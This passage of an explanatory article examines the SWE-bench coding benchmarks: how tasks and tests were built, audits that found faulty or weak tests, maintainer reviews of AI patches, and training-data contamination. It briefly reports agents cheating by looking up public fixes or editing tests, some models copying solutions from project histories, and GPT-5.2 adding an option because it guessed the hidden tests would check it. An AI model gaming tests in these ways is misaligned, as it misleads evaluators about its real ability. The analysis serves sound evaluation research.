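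SymPy's source code explains the crash. To stop SymPy from multiplying out a bracket, `kernS` inserts an invented name as an extra factor, so `2*(x+y)` becomes `2*_*(x+y)`. It stores the name in the variable `kern` and replaces the name in the formula with 1 at the end. In `(2*x)/(x-1)`, nothing multiplies a bracket in this way, so the function never created `kern`. It crashed when it then tried to check whether the name was in the formula.

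The repair moves that check so that it runs only when there is a name. An agent submits its repair as a *patch*, a standard format in which a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add:

```diff
 if ' ' in s:
     ...
-hit = kern in s
+    hit = kern in s
+else:
+    hit = False
```

The first line checks whether the formula has a place for an invented name, and the dots stand for the code that creates and inserts that name. The variable `hit` records whether the function needs to remove a name later.

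The human developer's pull request also added a line to SymPy's tests that checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` gives `2*x/(x-1)`. The old code crashes on this line, but with the patch the function returns the formula and the test passes. If SymPy's other relevant tests still pass, the agent has completed the task.

The agent's patch doesn't have to match the human one, because SWE-bench tests only what the repaired program does. For example, `kernS` already sets `hit` to `False` when it starts, so an agent could leave out the last two lines of the human patch and get the same behaviour. Mind2Web would count a departure from the recording as an error.

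### The tests an agent must pass

Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the *test patch*, and the remaining changes became the *gold patch*, the human fix. They then ran the tests with and without the gold patch and made two lists:

- *FAIL_TO_PASS* tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They check whether the agent has dealt with the issue.
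- *PASS_TO_PASS* tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

The agent receives the issue text and the old code, but neither list of tests nor the gold patch. It can run the tests already in the project and write its own. When it finishes, the original checker restores the old code, installs the program, adds the human developer's tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The agent passes the task only if every test on both lists passes. If $F$ is the set of FAIL_TO_PASS tests, $P$ is the set of PASS_TO_PASS tests, and $r_t$ is 1 when test $t$ passes and 0 when it doesn't,

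$$y = \prod_{t\in F} r_t \times \prod_{t\in P} r_t .$$

As in WebArena, a task scores 0 if any one of its checks scores 0. A missing test result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the checker can't apply to the code.

The median task in the original SWE-bench has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues sorted results into six types, and only "resolved" counts towards the success rate.

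| FAIL_TO_PASS tests | All PASS_TO_PASS tests pass | Some PASS_TO_PASS tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| None pass | No-op | Regression |

Most of the unsuccessful 2023 patches that the checker could apply were in the bottom row. They usually left the tested behaviour unchanged, though a sizeable minority also broke something.

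The tests can't detect every kind of damage, because the checker runs only the test files that the human developer changed (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). If a patch to `kernS` broke a part of SymPy whose tests are in another file, the agent could still pass.

### What the benchmark leaves to the scaffold

SWE-bench specifies only the input, which is an issue and a repository (the project's folder of code), and the output, which is a patch. The scaffold determines what the model reads, which tools it has and how many attempts it makes before submitting, so SWE-bench has no official list of actions or definition of a step. By contrast, WebArena specifies what an agent can observe and lists its basic actions, and Mind2Web requires one action on each stored page.

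Developers have used this freedom in different ways. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined 178 entries on the leaderboards for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified and identified 80 distinct approaches. Some had a single model follow a fixed procedure, while others had several agents that worked out the procedure as they worked on the task. Several kinds of design scored highly. Developers don't have to explain how they got their results, so the design of some entries is unclear.

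In the earliest setup, Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a search method that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. They put as many of the top files as would fit into the model's prompt, and the model wrote a patch in one go. This wasn't an agent in the usual sense, because the model couldn't open another file, run the program or find out whether the patch worked.

Claude 2 scored its 1.96% with the retrieved text limited to 13,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words). At that limit, the search found none of the files that the human developer had edited for 65% of tasks. Raising the limit to 50,000 tokens brought in the right files more often, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%, apparently because it had trouble finding the relevant lines among so much code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the developer had edited, it still resolved only 4.8% of the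 issues. Formatting was another obstacle, as the checker could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches in the 13,000-token setup.

Epoch AI's current scaffold gives the model a *command line*, where it can type instructions to the computer, and tools to view files, edit them and apply patches. For the kernS task, the model might search the repository for `kernS`, open the file, run the user's example to reproduce the crash, edit the code, and run the example again. If the edit caused a new error, the model would receive the error message and could try something else.

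| | Retrieval setup, 2023 | Epoch AI's scaffold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the files | A search program, before the model starts | The model, as it works |
| Can the model run the code? | No | Yes |
| Can it revise its patch? | No | Yes |
| Text limit | 13,000 tokens of retrieved text in Claude 2's best setting | 2 million tokens, plus 20 million reread from a cache |

An agent that can run commands could cheat by looking up the human fix, which is public and normally included in the repository's history. Epoch AI therefore blocks internet access and deletes any history from after the issue. It also tells the model not to edit the tests, since the checker will use the human developer's versions. A model that renamed a function and updated the project's tests to match could fail even if its program worked.

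Because the scaffold affects scores so much, the benchmark's makers compare models by running them all with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard. This scaffold is a simple loop whose only tool is a command line. The Bash Only scores are more useful for choosing between models, while the open leaderboard shows what developers can achieve with any scaffold.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

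Jimenez and colleagues collected the original tasks almost entirely by program. They started with 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then installed each old version and ran its tests. They dropped a task if installation or the test run hit an error, or if the human fix didn't make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

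They also tried to remove tasks whose tests used a function that existed only in the human fix. An agent could solve the problem but fail such a test because it gave its function another name. Their program searched for the error messages that these tests usually produce, but it couldn't detect tests that required something else the issue never mentioned.

One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how unfair the result could be. A user reported that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and ended the issue with "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent could reasonably make the option work or remove it. The hidden test instead required a warning that the option was "deprecated since version 0.22" and would be removed in version 0.24, in the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. Any other sensible fix would wrongly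 fail. Agents couldn't see that discussion, so OpenAI concluded that they would find the task nearly impossible.

### How OpenAI's reviewers chose 500

Finding such tasks takes human judgment, so OpenAI organised a review in 2024:

1. Its engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test potential reviewers. The 93 software developers who took part all had experience with Python. They didn't need to know the 12 projects beforehand, but had time to get familiar with them.
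2. OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random, and three developers reviewed each task separately.
3. Each developer rated how unclear the issue was and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject a valid solution. Both scales ran from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe problem. The developers also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major fault.
4. For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings. It removed a task if either rating was at least 2 or if a developer had reported another major fault.
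5. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those estimated at over an hour, and filled the remaining places at random.

In the notes that OpenAI published, the reviewer rated the kernS task 0 on both questions, noting that the issue included an example of the crash and that the test checked exactly that example. The scikit-learn task failed because of its test.

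Using the most severe of the three developers' ratings made the review strict. If each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would reject it is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. OpenAI accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept, but it still later found faulty tests among the 500.

The two main problems often occurred together. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Since only 68.3% of tasks were removed, at least 31.1% must have had both problems. This makes sense because a vague issue allows several valid solutions, while the tests may accept only the one the human developer chose.

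The reviewers' ratings shaped the final selection much more than the random draw did. Based on the percentages, about 539 tasks survived the review, so OpenAI had to drop only about 39 at random to reach 500.

### Twelve projects, but mostly Django

The 500 tasks come from the same 12 projects as the original benchmark, in somewhat different proportions. The table compares counts from Jimenez and colleagues with those from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026).

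| Project | Purpose | Original SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 850 (37.1%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| SymPy | Algebra | 386 (16.8%) | 75 (15.0%) |
| Sphinx | Writing documentation | 187 (8.2%) | 44 (8.8%) |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 184 (8.0%) | 34 (6.8%) |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 229 (10.0%) | 32 (6.4%) |
| pytest | Running tests | 119 (5.2%) | 19 (3.8%) |
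| Pylint | Finding errors in code | 57 (2.5%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| Requests | Sending requests to websites | 44 (1.9%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| seaborn | Drawing statistical charts | 22 (1.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Flask | Building small websites | 11 (0.5%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Astropy and xarray | Astronomy; labelled data tables | 205 (8.9%) | 44 (8.8%) |

Django accounts for nearly half the benchmark's tasks, and the top five projects in the table account for 83%. An agent that resolved 90% of the Django issues and 60% of the others would score 74%, but would score 62.5% if each of the 12 projects counted equally. With only one Flask task, the benchmark provides almost no evidence of an agent's ability to work on Flask.

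Django's share grew because a larger proportion of its tasks were kept. If the 1,699 reviewed tasks had the same proportions as the full set, about 37% of the Django tasks were included in the final 500, compared with about 25% of the others. One possible reason is that Django's fixes tend to be small, which leaves less room for disagreement about what the tests should accept. In the original benchmark, they changed 18.5 lines on average, compared with 32.8 for all projects.

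### Mostly short tasks

OpenAI reports that 196 of the 500 tasks were estimated to take under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Brand and Denain add that only three of the 45 were estimated to take over four hours, and they give the average size of the human fix for most of the time ranges.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39.2% | 5 |
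| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 51.8% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | Not reported |

The times are reviewers' guesses at how long a task would take an experienced engineer who knows the code and can find the solution. Real work may take longer. Brand and Denain describe a small trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the projects well, but the trial is a reason not to take "under 15 minutes" literally.

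Long tasks are rare even though OpenAI tried to keep them. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks, or about 377, would take over an hour. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed review, only 45 passed, or 12%, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. Long tasks usually involve more decisions, so there are more chances for the issue to be unclear or the tests to be too specific.

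The review therefore made the benchmark fairer but also narrower. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as *refactorings*, changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. Software engineers often start with an unclear request and have to find out what the user wants. SWE-bench Verified mostly leaves this skill out, because work on unclear requests is hard to mark fairly with fixed tests.

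### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified when run with Agentless, then the best of the open-source scaffolds that OpenAI tried. The model was the same, so the rise must have come mainly from the change of tasks. OpenAI had removed faulty tasks, and the new set also had a larger share of short ones. Either change could raise the score.

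OpenAI separated the two by comparing scores within each difficulty level. If the only change had been a larger share of short tasks, agents would have done about as well as before on tasks of the same length. This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, which was selected for easier tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffolds' average score rose within individual levels, most clearly in the two shortest, which have the most tasks.

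A rough calculation supports this. Tasks of under an hour made up 77.8% of the original benchmark and 91% of the new one. Suppose GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, which gives the change in length its greatest possible effect. It would then have solved $16/0.778$, or 20.6%, of the shorter ones, and at the same rate it would have scored

$$0.91 \times 20.6\% \approx 18.7\%$$

on the new mix. That explains less than 3 of the 17 points. A larger share of very short tasks among those under an hour could explain some more, but it wouldn't explain why scores rose within both of the shortest levels.

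Some of the tasks that OpenAI removed were possible to pass. If GPT-4o's overall score of 16% had come entirely from the 31.7% of tasks that survived, it would have passed about half of the remaining tasks, but it passed only a third. It must therefore also have passed around 8% of the removed tasks. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests, and others from sound tasks that a single strict reviewer had rejected.

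## Does passing SWE-bench Verified still show that an agent can fix software?

OpenAI's 2024 review rejected about two thirds of the tasks it covered but missed some faulty ones. By early 2026, progress on the benchmark's 500 tasks had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the benchmark again to find out whether limits in the agents or faults in the tasks had caused the slowdown.

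### OpenAI's second audit

The new audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

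| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A test is too *narrow* if it requires one particular way of writing the solution. One example is from Pylint, whose tool pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer wrote a new function for this called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent calls its function something else, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file, and a working solution fails.

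A test is too *wide* if it checks for things that the issue doesn't ask for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers whose $n$th power leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $p$. A user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` left 0 out of its answer. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and also made the function work when $p$ isn't prime. The SWE-bench task describes only the missing 0, but its tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

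### What a score above 84% means

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on Vals AI's list, which means it failed 15 of the 500 tasks and passed at least 67 of the faulty ones.

An agent can pass a faulty task in several ways. It might guess a name the test requires, such as `get_annotation`, which resembles `get_visibility`, a function imported on the same line. It might fix more than the issue asks for and happen to pass the extra tests. Or it might reproduce the human fix from its training data. A score above 84% therefore shows that the agent passed some tasks with unfair tests, but it doesn't prove contamination.

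The faults also make lower scores hard to interpret. The table shows what an agent's overall score implies about the 418 tasks that OpenAI didn't find faulty.

| Overall score | Failures | Faulty tasks passed | Possible success rate on the other 418 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 0 or more | 76.1% to 95.7% |
| 90% | 50 | 32 or more | 88.0% to 100% |
| 97% | 15 | 67 or more | 96.4% to 100% |

When the best scores were around 80%, the score alone didn't show how much room for improvement was left. An agent with that score might have solved nearly every fair task, or it might have failed about a quarter of them. At 97%, unfair tasks hardly affect the estimate of how many fair tasks an agent can solve, because it passed almost everything. They matter more for rankings at that level, since a lead of a few tasks can come entirely from unfair ones.

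Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raises the estimate to 10%. The two reviews covered different tasks, but 35% and OpenAI's 59.4% are far enough apart that the reviewers probably also differed in what they noticed or counted as a fault. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, which gave more chances to spot a fault.

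Both reviews concentrated on tasks that agents often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches. Tests that accept wrong patches are more likely to be in tasks that agents usually pass, which OpenAI left out of its audit.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for tests that let incorrect patches pass. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran them on the human fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed a real mistake.

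One example is a seaborn task from SWE-bench Lite. The issue asks for `PolyFit`, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, to handle missing data. The original test uses data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passes the original test, but the function still fails when only x has a missing value.

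Yu and colleagues found that 26 tasks (5.2%) in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The 5.2% is therefore the share of tasks on which a wrong patch is known to have passed, not the amount by which scores are too high. An agent that passed all 26 tasks with the average proportion of wrong patches would lose about four passes, or 0.8 percentage points.

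They also found mistakes in the parser, the program that reads the test log to determine which tests passed. Django's log sometimes splits a test's name over two lines, and the parser recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. A corrected parser caught 79 more wrong patches. With both improvements, Yu and colleagues identified 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes.

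Removing those passes changed the ranks of 11 leaderboard entries, or 24.4%. Zhu and colleagues cite this as evidence that 24% of the top 50 positions were incorrect, which sounds worse than it was. The Amazon Q Developer Agent had ranked first and devlo second, and the correction left them tied for first. One or two tasks can change the order of agents this close together.

Later work found many more weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.8%. TRAE, which had ranked first with a score of 78.8%, fell to fifth. At the average rejection rate, its score would drop to about 63%.

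The accuracy of the *SWE-ABS* figure depends on its added tests. Rejecting a patch is right if the new test checks something that any correct fix should do, but a test that checks a choice the human developer happened to make repeats the fault in the Pylint task. Brand and Denain also warn that extra tests may make a task impossible if only the human patch can pass them. The 5.2% seems to underestimate how many tasks have weak tests, but the 19.8% may overestimate how many passing patches are wrong.

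### Would the maintainers merge it?

Maintainers can judge a patch on more than whether it passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four versions of Claude released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

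The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They decided whether to accept each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. It also removed leftover debugging files, and both decisions favoured the agents.

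Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR then divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% would become an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for their strictness with human work. The gap appeared in all three projects and hardly changed when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

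Some of the rejected patches were false passes, because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code and the tests missed it. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench was never presented as a test for those problems, although a maintainer would still have to ask for changes. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

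The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim the agents couldn't write acceptable code, and expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches.

The maintainers in METR's study found fewer valid patches among the failures than OpenAI's audit might suggest. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue, while the audit reported unfair tests in more than half of the often-failed tasks. An agent can also make a real mistake on a task with unfair tests, so failing it can still be the correct result. METR's sample was also small and had no patches from Django, SymPy or Pylint, and maintainers who reject a third of human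 patches will reject some correct AI ones as well.

A different benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, provides newer evidence on code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also accounts for design preferences and a "taste judge" score.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
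| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic measure and last on the tasteful one. The tasks and judging differ from METR's, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable, but both sets of results suggest that tests alone can rank agents differently from how a team would rank them for its own code.

### What the models remember

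Even a correct patch may be weak evidence of an agent's ability if the model had already learned the fix in training. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. A model can also learn a fix from the project's later code without seeing the issue.

OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the human fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw information about the task out of the other model. It could change its approach after every answer and write the first words of the other model's reply. Another model rated how much new information about the task came out, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest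 examples.

All three models remembered something:

- Given part of a Django issue about logging in without a username, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix, including the exact condition `if username is None or password is None`.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in an Astropy task, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to describe a bug in Django's username check and reproduce the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places.

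The Astropy example is weaker than the other two because the human fix deletes the lines that Claude quoted. Those lines are part of the old code that every agent receives at the start, so quoting them shows that Claude knew Astropy's code, but not that it knew the solution.

OpenAI's announcement gives one example for each model and doesn't report how many tasks the probes succeeded on. The examples show that each model had seen some of the material, but not how much of the benchmark this affected.

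A different Django task provides better evidence that memory can help an agent pass. It is one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. Its tests unfairly require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it because the hidden tests would check new behaviour.

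A developer who knew later versions of Django would have had the same advantage as a model trained on them. Neither would have that advantage on a newly reported bug, because no later version exists yet.

### How much does memory raise the score?

Comparing an agent's patch with the human one can't show whether the model remembered the human patch. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that an agent may arrive at the same patch by reasoning, especially if the issue suggests a solution. An agent may also remember the idea behind a fix but write the code differently.

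They therefore looked at which fixes a model was likely to have seen, in two stages. To find out whether a project was in the training data, they chose distinctive words that recur in its code but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. They gave the model the code leading up to each word and checked whether it could supply the word. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

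$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^i(1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

If $P_0=0.1$, for instance, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would suggest the model had seen the project. Every closed model Wu and colleagues analysed appeared to have seen all the projects, which is unsurprising given how popular those projects are.

The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If the code at that point contained something similar to the fix or passed the task's tests, Wu and colleagues counted the task as contaminated. On open models whose training data is public, this stage detected about 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones.

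They then recalculated leaderboard scores from October 2025 using only the clean tasks. The table shows three of the top ten agents.

| Agent | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks only | All 42 tasks of 1 to 4 hours | Clean tasks of 1 to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 130 of 174 (74.7%) | 19 (45.2%) | 9 of 25 (36.0%) |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 96 of 149 (64.4%) | 14 (33.3%) | 5 of 21 (23.8%) |
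| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 14 (33.3%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

The largest relative fall overall among the top ten was 11.8% (8.3 percentage points), for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that should take a person one to four hours, the relative falls were 20% to 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models depend more on memory when bugs are harder to fix.

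That conclusion rests on very few tasks. TRAE passed nine of the 25 clean long tasks, and at its overall rate for long tasks it would have passed about 11. All ten agents' scores fell by a similar amount, but the agents attempted nearly the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models, so their results aren't ten independent confirmations.

The clean tasks may also be harder for another reason. A task often counts as clean because developers later rewrote or removed the fix, and code that needs repeated rewriting may be difficult to get right. Sorting tasks by estimated time only partly accounts for this difficulty. The fall in the overall score shrank from 42.5% for the 2023 model to 5.2% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues see as a sign that newer models generalise better. But if the clean tasks are simply harder, weak models would lose a larger share of their score on them than strong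 models, even if no model had memorised anything.

An agent can still fail a task when its model has already seen the fix. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 contaminated tasks that the top ten agents consistently failed, and in 16 of them the agents had looked for the bug in the wrong place. One task required changing a single line in a Django function that gets the name of a time zone, but the model edited a neighbouring function. The agents also consistently solved 61 clean tasks. About a third of those issues contained hints about the solution, but the agents still had to turn the hints into working code.

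Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to tell memory from reasoning by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine tasks five times each, in a new session each time. On the two Django tasks that OpenAI used in its GPT-5.2 and Gemini examples, Claude wrote the same patch every time, within about six seconds and without any visible reasoning. The patches worked even though Claude hadn't seen the project's files, so it must have remembered at least some of the code around the bug.

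On the Astropy task from OpenAI's Claude example, the same model first analysed the problem, then wrote patches that varied between sessions and weren't close to the human one. Knowing the code evidently didn't stop it from working out a fix. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how often the model recalls a patch or works one out, and Song tested a newer Claude model than OpenAI did. Identical patches also don't prove that the model memorised the fix, because a two-line fix may have only one obvious form.

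### What a high score still shows

Brand and Denain concluded in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Such scores now exist. Vals AI's list of September 1, 2026 is headed by three models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 |
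| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 482 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 |

Memory alone probably doesn't explain results like these, given how well weaker agents did on the clean tasks a year earlier. These agents can probably produce a working fix for most clearly described bugs in well-known Python projects. The scores are much weaker evidence about private code that a model has never seen, and METR's study is a reason not to assume that the fixes are ready to merge. The scores also can't show which of the three models is best, because the gap between first and third is four tasks, less than the difference between two runs of the same agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments.

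Some organisations still publish the score. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 95% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8 in June 2026, both averaged over five trials. The SWE-bench team was still running its own leaderboard in May. The most likely reason to keep reporting the score is that results for older models make it possible to track progress from 2024 onwards.

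OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and has urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still publishes results, but by November 2026 it had labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and come from a different set of projects, some of them private. OpenAI's probes had also found less contamination there. They found a few cases, but no model could reproduce a complete human-written fix from memory.

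Objections came the next day in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that describes an audit, done with help from Claude, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was weak tests. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task has tests that require a wrong answer. In the program flipt, the operator for "is not one of" mistakenly did the same as "is one of". Its developers later corrected this, but the benchmark uses the original tests, so an agent fails if it writes the operator correctly.

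Later in 2026 OpenAI did its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task in its original code and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

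OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was faulty and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Many of the faults were ones it had also found in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that require details the agent couldn't know. The engineers also reported weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as many as the agents did. Weak tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so the 30% can't be used to calculate a maximum possible score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

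OpenAI traces the faults to how both benchmarks were built. Developers write the tests in a pull request, often after a long discussion, to check one particular change, and don't design them to accept every other solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

Some companies have moved to other benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) compares coding models on FrontierCode, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, and its main results table leaves out SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, scores 47.5% on FrontierCode and 72.7% on DeepSWE. A test that is too easy can also hide large differences between models. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 91.4% to 88.8% on Terminal-Bench version 2.1, but by 55.8% to 37.3% on the harder version 4.

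## How do the splits differ, and what do they say about generalisation?

A model can benefit from its training data without memorising any answers. An agent trained on one airline's website may learn how its date picker works and what happens after it clicks "Search". Some of this will help on another airline's site, but less of it will help on a library's. To measure how far such learning carries over, researchers need test tasks that differ from the training tasks in known ways. Of the three benchmarks, only Mind2Web has separate test sets for this. WebArena has no training tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a single test set.

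### Mind2Web's three test sets

Deng and colleagues split Mind2Web's 2,350 tasks into three test sets and a training set. They first put every task under two of the five broad headings, information and service, in the *cross-domain* test set. They put all the tasks on certain travel, shopping and entertainment websites in the *cross-website* set. They then drew 20% of the remaining tasks at random for the *cross-task* set and kept the other 1,009 for training.

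The table shows where one invented task, booking the cheapest flight from Chicago to Denver on May 3, would belong.

| Test set | Tasks | What the training data includes | Where the flight task would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | Other tasks on the same website | An airline's site, if the training data has other tasks from that site |
| Cross-website | 177 | Other websites in the same domain | An airline's site that is missing from the training data, which covers other airlines |
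| Cross-domain | 912 | Nothing under the same broad heading | Any airline's site, if the training data had no travel sites at all |

The last row is hypothetical, because travel is one of the headings in the training data. *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more realistic case, booking a driving test on a state government's website. An agent trained on booking flights has filled in many dates but has never used a site of that kind.

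### Check the version

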